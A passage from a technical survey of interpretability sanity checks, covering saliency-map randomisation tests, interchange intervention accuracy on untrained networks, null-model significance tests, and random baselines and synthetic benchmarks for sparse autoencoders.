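where σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a constant. If the maps are independent noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is usually tiny. A method that draws random numbers therefore gets an almost perfect result. Adebayo and colleagues' calibration shows the same thing, since the near-zero similarity they measured for noise is also what an ideal method would get.

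Real gradients are noisy too. Suppose a map consists of a stable pattern plus noise with four times the pattern's variance, and randomising the weights replaces only the noise. The correlation between the maps before and after randomisation would be 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, so the method would seem highly sensitive to the weights even though the pattern had not changed.

The other argument is that the layers still intact can keep a faithful map similar after randomisation. Cascading randomisation starts at the output, so some early layers keep their learned weights until the last step. If those layers don't respond to a patch of lake or grass, later layers can't respond to it either. A faithful map should then give that patch no importance before or after randomisation.

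Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Binder and colleagues compare two groups of activations that feed into a unit with random weights. By their formula, if the groups are equally large and every activation in one is at least ten times those in the other, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of outweighing the stronger. Regions that strongly activate the intact layers will therefore usually dominate the new map too.

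Networks with *skip connections* preserve even more, because these connections copy activations past a layer, so information bypasses the randomised weights. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of ResNet-34, which has skip connections, its scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes remained strongly correlated with the originals. If a network behaves similarly after randomisation, a faithful map should also stay similar.

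Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects a map, but shouldn't be used to rank methods whose maps do change. They admit that the deletion test isn't a perfect standard either, because it creates implausible images, so guided backpropagation's success on that test doesn't prove that its maps are right.

### Repairing the test

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two revisions to the randomisation test. One, the smooth version, averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing maps. It also randomises layers starting from the input, so that no learned early layers remain below the random ones. Averaging made gradient-based methods look worse, as expected from Binder and colleagues' argument, but hardly affected guided backpropagation.

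Averaging 50 copies reduced the largest difference in SSIM between methods only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. Either noise accounts for only about a tenth of the gap, or the averaging leaves much of the noise in place.

The efficient version avoids comparing two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the attributions of each map into bins, computes the entropy ξ of the resulting histogram, and reports

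(ξ(random) − ξ(trained)) / ξ(trained)

If the entropy rises from 2.0 to 2.5, the score is 0.25. A higher score is better, assuming that a random network should have a less orderly explanation. This version ranked guided backpropagation above the gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the original result.

The score ignores position because it is based on a histogram of the attribution values. If randomisation moved all the importance from the bird to the background without changing the values, the score would be zero, although the map would have changed completely. Hedström and colleagues also included random attributions as a lower bound, but in some settings GradCAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP ranked slightly lower.

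Hedström and colleagues used MetaQuantus, the reliability framework from 2023, to compare all three versions in 16 combinations of data, network and explanation methods. The original test never had the best average. It scored between 0.52 and 0.69, against 0.55 to 0.74 for the efficient version and 0.53 to 0.69 for the smooth one, and many of the differences were within the margin of error. These scores are modest, since a metric that never changes gets 0.5.

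### How the similarity measure can decide the result

The choice of measure can also affect the verdict for reasons other than noise. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tests a small classifier of medical images that produces its own heat maps. Judged by cosine similarity, the method seems to fail clearly, because the maps from before and after full randomisation still had a similarity of 0.963. It passes on two other measures, since the most important tenth of the image regions overlapped by only 0.109, compared with 0.10 expected by chance, and the rank correlation was negative.

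Cosine similarity treats each map as a long list of numbers and measures the angle between the lists. If all the values are positive and nearly equal, the angle is small even when the maps have different patterns. Two unrelated maps with values spread evenly between 0.9 and 1.1 have a similarity of about 0.997. *qZACH-ViT* therefore warns against relying on cosine similarity alone for smooth maps.

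Whether GradCAM passed in the original study also depended on the similarity measure. On ImageNet, its SSIM stayed among the highest, along with those of the two methods that failed, perhaps because its maps are coarse. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), by contrast, SSIM was the only measure that showed a change when the last three layers of a classifier were randomised. That study uses the randomisation test as a complementary diagnostic and cites its known shortcomings.

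Researchers running the test also choose whether to compare signed attributions or their absolute values. Binder and colleagues cite a reply by Mukund Sundararajan and Ankur Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, who showed that the method passes if the signs are kept. Keeping them seems fairer where the sign carries meaning, because a pixel that counts for a class and one that counts against it play opposite roles. Absolute values are still informative if users will see only an unsigned heat map.

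### What a failure or a pass proves

If the whole network has been randomised and the correct map should have changed, a saliency map that stays the same by every reasonable measure is strong evidence that the method doesn't reflect what the network learned. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) applies this principle to written descriptions of a language model's activations and concludes that a description that stays the same gives no information about the model. That goes slightly too far because, as Adebayo and colleagues note, a map could still reflect the architecture, which is part of the model even though training didn't produce it.

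Partial randomisation supports weaker conclusions. *FedXCrop* (2026), on detecting crop diseases from photographs, reports these rank correlations between the original maps and those after cascading randomisation:

| Random layers | GradCAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 0.392 | 0.746 |
| Classifier and last block | 0.365 | 0.808 |
| Whole network | 0.177 | 0.256 |

*FedXCrop* concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails because image structure, rather than learning, determines much of its map. But in the first two rows most of the network still has its learned weights, so a faithful map might also stay similar. SmoothGrad also averages away noise that would otherwise lower its correlation. The two methods are much closer when the whole network is random. The test used only 40 images.

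Comparing the maps with the input can help separate these explanations. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) tests integrated gradients on a weather model, with five sets of random weights. It measures how closely the trained and random maps resemble each other, and how closely each resembles the input. If both resembled the input, their similarity to each other might come from the weather data rather than from anything the model had learned.

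A pass proves less than a failure, even when the whole network is random and the measure is sound. In the two-input model, the correct gradient is (w₁, w₂). A faulty method that reported (w₂, w₁) would depend on the weights just as much, so it would also pass, even though it credits each input with the other's influence. A pass also proves less than a failure when researchers use untrained networks or random SAE dictionaries as null baselines for other kinds of explanation.

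## Causal alignment scores on untrained networks

Researchers can also use untrained networks to test claims about which algorithm a network uses. Many of these claims rest on *causal abstraction*, a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly summarises a more complicated system. Its usual metric, *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA), requires researchers to change the network's activations and predict the new output. Some untrained networks get a perfect score, even though this test looks more demanding than comparing heat maps.

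### Swapping one variable

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a task with two pairs of objects. The answer is "true" if the objects match in both pairs (A A B B) or in neither (A B C D), and "false" if they match in only one (A B C C). A natural algorithm computes whether the left pair matches and whether the right pair matches, then checks whether these two intermediate variables agree.

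A network could give the right answers without computing either variable. An *interchange intervention*, which is a form of patching, tests for this. The experimenter picks two inputs, a base and a source, and replaces one variable's value in the base with its value in the source. The algorithm gives the prediction:

| | Left pair equal? | Right pair equal? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: A B C C | no | yes | false |
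| Source: D D E F | yes | no | false |
| Base with the source's left value | yes | yes | true |

The experimenter then makes the same change in the network by copying the activations that supposedly represent the left variable from the source run into the base run. If the network now outputs "true", the swap counts as a success. Both inputs have the answer "false", so carrying over the answer from either one would fail. IIA is the share of swaps, over many input pairs, in which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

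### Finding where a variable is

The experimenter has to know which activations represent the variable, and they may not be particular neurons. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that computes "x₁ and x₂", where each input is 0 or 1. It has two neurons:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The output is "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1.

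Suppose the base is (0, 1), the source is (1, 1), and the experimenter swaps the first variable. The algorithm now has 1 and 1, so it predicts "true". If h₁ represented x₁, copying its value from the source should have the same effect. But h₁ is 0.60 in the source and h₂ is 0.94 in the base. Their sum is only 1.54, so the network outputs "false".

This is the only failure among the 16 combinations of base and source, so the IIA for this variable is 15/16, or 94%. That score is less impressive than it sounds, because a network that always output "false" would get 75%.

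The two neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so undoing the rotation recovers x₁ and x₂ exactly. If the experimenter swaps x₁ after undoing the rotation and then reapplies it, the neurons' values become 0.60 and 1.28. Their sum is 1.88, and the output is "true". All 16 swaps succeed this way.

The rotation is an *alignment map*, an invertible function that rewrites the activations so that each variable has its own coordinates. Geiger and colleagues find such maps by *distributed alignment search*, which freezes the network and trains a rotation to make the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's. This training therefore optimizes nearly the same quantity that IIA measures.

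On the equality task, the best rotation reached an IIA of 100% in the first layer of a network 16 neurons wide, while a search over groups of neurons reached only 60%. In the third layer, rotations did no better than chance (50%). The network seemed to compute the two equalities early but no longer represent them separately by the end.

Geiger and colleagues also tried the search on untrained networks. IIA didn't rise above chance in small networks, but it did when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-dimensional input. They took this as a check that the method can't construct entirely new behaviour from random structure, but the results for small networks support that interpretation better than the results for wide ones.

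### Perfect scores without training

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be a rotation, so *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compares three kinds of map. The simplest selects individual neurons, the second is a rotation, and the third is a reversible neural network, which can transform the activations in complicated nonlinear ways but still has an exact inverse.

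With the reversible network as the alignment map, IIA on the equality task was nearly perfect in every layer. The two equalities had seemed to be lost by the third layer only because the earlier maps were rotations. The most complex maps also exceeded 80% IIA on a network with random weights, in the best of five runs.

Sutter and colleagues then used Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. The task was to complete sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. The algorithm then outputs the other person's name.

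The experiment covered four model sizes, from 31 to 410 million parameters, and only the two largest models learned the task. Yet the reversible network found a perfect alignment for untrained models of every size. The two smallest models scored lower after training than before.

### How the map does the computation

An untrained Pythia model has not learned to distinguish givers from receivers, but its middle-layer activations still encode the whole sentence. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random real-valued weights almost surely gives different inputs different activations. A powerful map can recover the sentence from these activations, compute who is giving, and store the result in the coordinates that the experimenter will swap.

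After the swap, the map's inverse turns the coordinates back into activations. The coordinates now contain the names from the base sentence and the giver's position from the source, which are enough to determine the algorithm's answer. If there are activations that the random upper layers will convert into that answer, a sufficiently flexible inverse can produce them. The map has then carried out the algorithm, and the network has only stored the input and passed on the result.

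A network can fail the task and still get 100% interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), even if the alignment map is invertible. Without a swap, the inverse exactly undoes the map, so the network gives its usual wrong answers. But IIA scores the runs with swaps. A swap usually creates a combination of coordinates that no single sentence produces, and the map can be chosen so that such a combination gives any output.

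Sutter and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, any algorithm is a causal abstraction of any network. They assume that the possible inputs can be listed, that no layer loses information about the input, and that every layer can still lead to every output. The network must also have enough neurons, arranged in a suitable order, and solve the task. The requirement to solve the task applies to runs without swaps, and the Pythia results show that IIA can be high even when the network doesn't meet it.

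The theorem proves that a perfect map exists, but training may not find it. On the equality task, Sutter and colleagues also tried an algorithm whose only intermediate variable is a copy of the first object, and IIA stayed near 50% even with the reversible network. With 1,000 training examples, the map reached over 99% on those examples, but with 1.28 million it never exceeded 55%. The map was probably too small to memorise the complicated function that the theorem requires.

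The most direct evidence against flexible maps comes from networks whose algorithm is known. Let A, B and C be three equality tests. "(A and B) or (B and C)" always gives the same answer as "B and (A or C)", but the intermediate steps differ. Sutter and colleagues trained networks to use one algorithm or the other using interchange intervention training, which rewards a network for responding to swaps as the algorithm would.

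From the second layer on, the correct algorithm scored 100% with rotations, while the wrong one scored about 75% in one network and 65% in the other. When the map was a reversible network instead, both algorithms scored nearly 100%. IIA therefore distinguished the correct algorithm from the wrong one with the simple map but not with the powerful one.

### Constraining the map

A simple map may miss variables that the network encodes in a complicated way, while a powerful one can find variables that the network doesn't use. Researchers can constrain the map in several ways, each of which assumes something about how networks represent information.

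One option is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. This assumes the *linear representation hypothesis*, that networks store each variable along a direction or in a flat subspace of the activations. Sutter and colleagues recommend this restriction only where there is reason to believe the hypothesis holds for the variables being studied, and they cite several studies as evidence against the hypothesis. One of these studies found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because a circle lies in a plane, which a rotation can isolate.

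*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes the circle as a multi-dimensional linear feature. It reports that, as of August 2025, no pretrained large language model was known to encode a causal variable non-linearly, but it cites small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, whose representations are clearly non-linear.

*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even a linear map can give a false result, by joining causally unrelated features to imitate the variable the researcher is looking for. In one example, the gender of a sentence's subject appears to control whether the verb is singular or plural. The trade-off between flexibility and false results also exists among linear maps. Pure rotations failed to recover meaningful representations on tasks that needed more flexibility, but adding a further linear transformation made spurious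 pathways more likely.

A second approach allows complex maps but penalises their complexity, on the assumption that a variable the network really uses is easy to extract. Results from different stages of training give this some support. The 410-million-parameter Pythia model began to learn the names task at around step 3,000. An eight-layer map had near-perfect IIA at every checkpoint, including the untrained one. One- and two-layer maps reached perfect IIA only as training went on, and linear maps came close only at the end, roughly following the model's own accuracy.

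The complexity needed for a good alignment thus fell as the model learned the task, even though the best achievable IIA hardly changed. A plot of IIA against complexity would show this, but a single score from the eight-layer map would not. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity a given gain in IIA justifies. They point out that researchers debated the same question about *probes*, small classifiers trained to read a variable from a network's activations, and never settled it.

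The third constraint requires the map to work on new inputs, which assumes that the network encodes a variable the same way for all of them. In the main Pythia experiment, the test sentences were new but reused names from training. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, they found no alignment for the untrained 410-million-parameter model, even with a complex map. For the trained model, the reversible network still gave a perfect alignment, and the linear map gave a reasonably good one.

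But new inputs don't always expose the problem. The untrained network on the equality task scored over 80% on vectors it had never received. Those vectors came from the same distribution as the training data, whereas the new names changed something the map had relied on. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the science of AI training, recommends tests that preserve the proposed mechanism but break competing shortcuts, which requires some idea of what the shortcuts are.

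### The dead salmon test

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a more general check. Its name comes from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that responded to the emotions in the pictures. The neuroscientists had run so many statistical tests that some were bound to succeed by chance, and had deliberately not corrected for this.

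The equivalent in interpretability is a method that finds an explanation in a network known to contain no relevant mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats such a network as a null hypothesis, extending the logic of the saliency randomisation tests to any method that produces a score:

1. Choose a statistic that measures how well the explanation fits, such as IIA or the accuracy of a probe.
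2. Apply the interpretability method to the trained network and record the result, T.
3. Make B copies of the network with the same architecture but new random weights.
4. Apply the whole method to each copy, including training a new map or probe, and record the results.
5. Count the copies that score at least as high as T, and compute p = (1 + count) / (B + 1).

If three of 100 random networks match or beat the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator keeps the false positive rate at or below the chosen threshold. With B random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/(B + 1), so at least 20 are needed to get below the usual threshold of 0.05.

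With the eight-layer map and familiar names, the trained Pythia model would probably fail this test. If it and all 100 random copies had an IIA of 100%, p would be 1. The random copies must also get the same number of attempts as the trained network. For example, Geiger and colleagues report the best of three runs for their rotations, so a fair comparison would use the best of three runs for each random network.

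*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to probes. In the language model BERT, probes for whether a film review is positive or negative beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on 100 randomised versions of BERT. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, beat those on the randomised versions only in the middle layers.

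Despite these failures, BERT has much of the information, because it is already present in the vectors for individual words and survives a pass through random layers. The test measures what training adds beyond that, not whether a probe can find the information.

The choice of null model affects the result. In an experiment on whether Pythia represents the locations of places, researchers randomised the main layers but kept the trained word vectors. The vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance in latitude and longitude. Random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained model's final layers explained significantly more than the random ones.

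Some null models are useless for some methods. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests randomly rotating the activations, but a linear probe can learn to undo the rotation, so its accuracy would stay about the same.

### Why passing is a low bar

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls correcting such artifacts "a low bar". Beating random networks shows that an explanation fits something training produced, but other explanations may fit equally well. In the paper's example, two components, A and B, each copy the same input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. Ablating either one alone to zero leaves the output unchanged. Circuits containing only A, only B, or both are all perfectly faithful by that measure.

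An interchange intervention can distinguish the candidate circuits. If X is 0 and the experimenter sets A to the value it has when X is 1, the output becomes 1, which the circuit with only B doesn't predict. The reverse swap rules out the circuit with only A, leaving the correct circuit, which has both. IIA is therefore more discriminating than simple ablation, but the experimenter has to choose swaps that distinguish the candidates, and in a large network nobody knows in advance which swaps will do that.

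The networks with a known algorithm show how a wrong explanation could pass a comparison with untrained networks. In one of them, the wrong procedure had an IIA of about 75% with rotations, while a swap with no effect would score 50%. If untrained networks stayed near 50%, the wrong procedure's score would be highly significant by comparison. It looks wrong only beside the 100% score of the procedure that the network was trained to use, and a researcher who hadn't thought of that procedure couldn't make that comparison.

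## Random baselines for sparse autoencoders

Researchers can test a metric on an untrained language model to see how it scores explanations of a network that has learned nothing. With sparse autoencoders (SAEs), they can also keep the trained language model and randomise part of the SAE. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* and found that partly random SAEs score almost as well as fully trained ones on several standard metrics.

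An SAE's decoder is the dictionary of directions, and its encoder computes which directions are active on a given input and how strongly. An SAE feature is one direction together with the inputs that activate it. The usual measure of reconstruction is *explained variance*, which is R² applied to activations. It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average.

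### Good reconstruction from the wrong directions

An SAE can reconstruct activations well with few active features and still miss the features the model uses, though researchers often treat such reconstruction as a sign that it has found them. Suppose an activation is the sum of two true features, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The single direction (0.71, 0.71) reconstructs it perfectly but matches neither feature.

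Korznikov and colleagues tested this inference on synthetic activations. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the true features, and made each activation by summing about 20 of them with random strengths. They then trained four SAE architectures, each with 3,200 directions and a target of 20 active features to match the data. They measured recovery by the cosine similarity between each true feature and the closest SAE direction. A random dictionary of this size would typically reach about 0.34.

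When all the features were equally common, three architectures (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK reached a cosine similarity above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth architecture, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them. TopK allows exactly 20 active features on every input, while the others enforce the limit less strictly. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that the hard limit allows fewer alternative solutions.

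In a more realistic version, the most common feature appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about three in a million. All four architectures now explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

Those low percentages are less concerning because, with these frequencies, the most common 7–9% of features account for 50–59% of all feature occurrences. Much of the explained variance therefore probably comes from features that the SAEs did find. The version with equal frequencies is stronger evidence against explained variance as a metric, because there the SAEs reconstructed well with almost no correct directions. TopK's success also shows that the features could be recovered. TopK also did best on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark with correlated features.

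### Freezing half of the SAE

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with three restricted versions:

- The *frozen decoder* has random directions that never change. Only the encoder learns.
- The *soft-frozen decoder* starts with random directions, and each can move only as long as its cosine similarity with its starting point stays at 0.8 or more.
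- The *frozen encoder* has random encoder weights. The SAE learns only its directions and the thresholds at which features become active.

If a metric reflects how well an SAE has learned the model's features, the fully trained version should win easily. Most of the experiments used Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, with 73,728 directions in a 2,304-dimensional space. Besides explained variance, Korznikov and colleagues used three metrics:

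- *Automated interpretability* tests whether a description of a feature predicts when it is active. A language model writes the description from up to 15 passages that activate the feature strongly. Another copy then uses it to guess which of 100 passages activate the feature. Half of them do, so random guessing gets 0.5.
- *Sparse probing* picks the feature whose activity differs most between two kinds of text, such as positive and negative reviews. The score is the accuracy of a simple classifier that uses only that feature. Guessing again gets 0.5.
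- *Causal editing* transfers some feature values from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but leaves other facts alone, such as the language people speak there. The score averages success at changing the target and at preserving the rest.

The best restricted SAE got 0.79 on reconstruction, against 0.85 for the fully trained one. The corresponding scores were 0.87 and 0.90 on automated interpretability, 0.69 and 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 on causal editing. The frozen decoder supplied the probing score and the soft-frozen decoder the other three. No single baseline came close on everything, as these results for the BatchTopK architecture show:

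| | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Even the frozen decoder in this table contains some information about the data, because Korznikov and colleagues drew its directions from a distribution with the same covariance as the real activations.

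Their claim that the baselines "match" fully trained SAEs is too strong. Across two layers of Gemma and one layer of the larger Llama-3-8B, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Three training runs per SAE are too few to show that the scores are equal in the remaining comparisons. Still, their argument requires only that the gaps be small, which is true on several metrics.

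### What the restricted SAEs can still learn

A small gap may mean that the metric is weak, that the restricted SAE has learned something real, or both. Determining which requires knowing what part of the SAE the metric measures.

Automated interpretability and sparse probing depend only on when a feature is active, which the encoder controls. When the decoder is frozen, the encoder can still learn, for example, to activate a feature only on legal text, even if the feature's direction is random. A high interpretability score for that feature would then be correct. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that the encoder mostly learns to select the random directions that best fit the activations, but they don't claim to have confirmed this.

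The frozen encoder is the better null baseline for these two metrics because random weights largely determine when its features are active. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7 on automated interpretability, while the fully trained SAE averaged 0.90. The metric therefore distinguishes trained activity patterns from random ones, although a researcher who displayed only the best features might not notice the difference.

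Sparse probing looks weaker. The frozen encoder scored 0.638, and its advantage over guessing was 62% of the fully trained SAE's. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary, since some of its tens of thousands of features will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

The soft-frozen decoder is much less random than its name suggests. A cosine of 0.8 leaves room for a learned component of length 0.6 at right angles to the starting direction:

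d = 0.8 × (random start) + 0.6 × (learned component)

A direction can therefore reach a cosine of about 0.6 with a feature of the model, while two random directions in this space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The results at different limits show how much a little freedom helps:

| Minimum cosine with the random start | Explained variance | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (completely frozen) | 0.430 | 0.562 |
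| 0.95 | 0.691 | 0.681 |
| 0.80 | 0.785 | 0.728 |
| No limit | 0.852 | 0.720 |

Causal editing performance changes most between the 0.95 limit and complete freezing, which suggests that even small movements carry a lot of learned information. Korznikov and colleagues instead emphasise how little performance drops when the limit tightens from 0.80 to 0.95.

The soft-frozen result still counts against causal editing as a test of whether an SAE has found the model's own directions. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that if a model's feature points in an arbitrary direction, the chance that any soft-frozen direction can reach it is below 10⁻³¹⁵. Even the best-placed one could reach a cosine similarity of only about 0.67 with the feature. An SAE can therefore edit facts as well as a fully trained one without containing the model's own directions. This matters because researchers label and manipulate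 individual SAE directions as if each represented a concept.

One reply is that SAE features may be meaningful in groups rather than individually. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by letting the probe use five features. The best baseline was still within 8% of the fully trained SAE, which they count as evidence against the idea. However, for BatchTopK in the first table the gap widened from 0.029 to 0.052, and for JumpReLU from 0.002 to 0.053, which gives the idea some support.

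Causal editing also has a narrow range on some models. On Llama-3-8B, one frozen-decoder SAE collapsed, with an explained variance of 0.000 and probing accuracy no better than guessing. It still scored 0.485 on causal editing, against 0.527 for the fully trained version. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, since it would fail to change the target but preserve everything else. So on that model, a score close to the trained SAE's is very weak evidence of what a baseline has learned. The range was wider at the Gemma layer in the tables, where the SAE with a completely frozen decoder scored well below the trained one.

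Korznikov and colleagues ran the restricted SAEs only on real activations. Running them on the synthetic activations too would help to show whether the metric is weak or the baseline learns, because the experimenter could count how many true features each SAE recovers.

The original abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, from February 2026, concluded that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The revised version concludes only that current metrics can't show that an SAE has learned meaningful features, and states that this is not a judgment against SAEs in general. The evidence fits the revised conclusion better. Korznikov and colleagues now recommend training all three baselines on the same data as any new SAE architecture and reporting the gap between the SAE and the baselines separately for each metric.

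### SAEs trained on random language models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model rather than the SAE. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they compared the trained model, the same model before training, and two versions with new random weights on the same scale as the trained ones, one of which kept the trained word vectors. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh noise in place of every word's vector, so that no word had a consistent representation.

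Their version of automated interpretability gives a language model a feature's description and passages with some words marked, and the model predicts whether the marked words are the ones that activate the feature. For the largest Pythia model, SAEs on the trained and random versions got overlapping scores, while the noise control stayed near chance. Reconstruction was also broadly similar. In the smallest models, the random versions had lower interpretability scores, in line with an earlier study where such scores distinguished trained from random one-layer transformers.

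The features of a random network are easy to describe because the network still represents each word consistently. In one random version of the largest model, a feature responded to the word "small", and its description mentioned adjectives of size. Such a description can predict the feature's activity well, so a high score isn't a mistake. But the feature reflects the input text rather than anything the network has learned. Similarly, probes on a randomised BERT can detect the sentiment of a film review from its words.

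SAEs can also reconstruct a random network's activations well because random weights can preserve sparsity already in the input. Suppose the input to a layer is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, where D holds the directions and z their strengths. Multiplying x by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but leaves z as sparse as before, so an SAE can still exploit the sparsity. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks make their inputs sparser, and they leave open which effect matters more.

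One comparison of trained and random models measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words, using the entropy of the words' shares of the total activity. A feature that responds only to "small" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to four words has an entropy of 1.39. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models but stayed low in the random ones.

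High entropy alone doesn't indicate an abstract concept, because the noise control's features had high entropy too, though they were hard to describe. Only the trained models had features that were both spread over many words and well described, and an average score over 100 features hides them. So Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs find nothing in trained models beyond what they find in random ones.

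### Results in favour of SAEs

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) made a similar comparison on GPT-2 with a metric that does distinguish the trained model from the random one: the share of features that reappear when the SAE is retrained from a different random start. A large share reappeared on the trained GPT-2 across a wide range of matching thresholds, but the share collapsed on a random GPT-2, even though automated interpretability scores could still be high. Stability doesn't prove that a feature is correct, but this difference is good evidence that SAEs respond to something the model learned in training.

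The same metric would probably expose soft-frozen decoders. Suppose two of them start from unrelated random directions, and training moves one direction in each as far as the constraint allows towards the same feature. The cosine between those two directions would be only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, too low to count as a match under any strict threshold.

Other work judges SAEs by how well they steer the output of language models. *AxBench*, a 2025 steering benchmark, found that simple baselines outperformed SAEs and that prompting worked best. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), a partial rebuttal, reports that SAEs perform about as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights, when the SAE features are carefully selected and labelled.

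This answers *AxBench* more than it answers Korznikov and colleagues. Good steering shows that SAE features are useful, but a soft-frozen SAE might steer as well as a trained one, just as it matched a trained one at causal editing. To credit the steering to the learned directions, researchers would need to select and label a frozen SAE's features with the same care and show that they steer worse.

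### A random dictionary as a control

Some researchers now include random SAEs in their experiments. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) trains five SAEs with random decoders alongside five ordinary ones, and *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* includes SAEs with randomised weights or shuffled directions among its controls.

Chen, Le and colleagues (October 2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, used the control to test whether their main result depended on the SAE. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on examples of calling software functions, then looked for changes in which SAE features are active together. Using 500 passages of ordinary text, they linked features in layer 14 to features in layer 22 that were active at the same time, and kept the 10,000 strongest links.

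To compare two models, Chen and colleagues divided the number of links in both sets by the number in either. The original and fine-tuned models had a similarity of 0.937, so fine-tuning replaced about 325 of the 10,000 links. To gauge normal variation, they used six versions of the same model trained by reinforcement learning, which differed in random seed, number of steps and, in one case, reward. Those versions had an average similarity of 0.963 with one another, with a standard deviation of 0.0016. The fine-tuned model's score was 15.9 standard deviations below that average.

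Chen and colleagues then replaced the SAE's encoder with 32,768 random directions, with about as many active at once as in the trained SAE. All the similarities fell, but the fine-tuned model still stood out just as clearly (z = −16.4). They concluded that a trained dictionary is needed only to name the affected features, not to detect the change. This makes sense because a large set of random directions preserves much of the geometry of the activations, so a shift in the activations remains visible.

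Because the random baseline succeeds here, the finding that fine-tuning changed the model isn't evidence for the SAE's features, though a reader who saw only the −15.9 might have assumed it was. The baseline's success doesn't undermine the finding itself.

The control is limited because Chen and colleagues tried only one random dictionary and compared it only with the reinforcement-learning runs. The more relevant comparison is with repeated runs of the same fine-tuning, where the trained SAE gave z = −17.8. They treat z as a description of size rather than a significance test because the pairs of runs overlap.

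Chen and colleagues also do not claim that fine-tuning changed the model's mechanism. Many of the lost links connected layer-14 features to one very common feature in layer 22. These features were active together less often after fine-tuning, but ablating the layer-14 features affected the common feature at least as strongly in the fine-tuned model as in the original.

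## Synthetic activations with known features

Korznikov and colleagues tested explained variance on synthetic activations with known features. A larger synthetic model now allows similar tests of several metrics that developers use to compare sparse autoencoder (SAE) architectures. Researchers can train many SAEs on it, measure how well each recovers the known features, and check whether a metric ranks the SAEs in the same order.

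### How SynthSAEBench makes an activation

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) defines 16,384 features, each a fixed direction in a 768-dimensional space. Because there are far more features than dimensions, the directions have to overlap, which researchers call superposition. A typical feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour.

The features also depend on one another. Of the 16,384, 10,880 belong to 128 family trees, in which each parent has four children and a child can be active only if its parent is. The benchmark draws one activation as follows:

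1. Draw a random number for every feature, with slight correlations between features. A feature becomes active if its number exceeds a threshold, which is lower for common features.
2. Give each active feature a random strength, on average between 4 and 5.
3. Switch off any feature whose parent is inactive. If several children of one parent are active, keep one at random.
4. Scale each child's strength by how strong its parent is compared with the parent's average.
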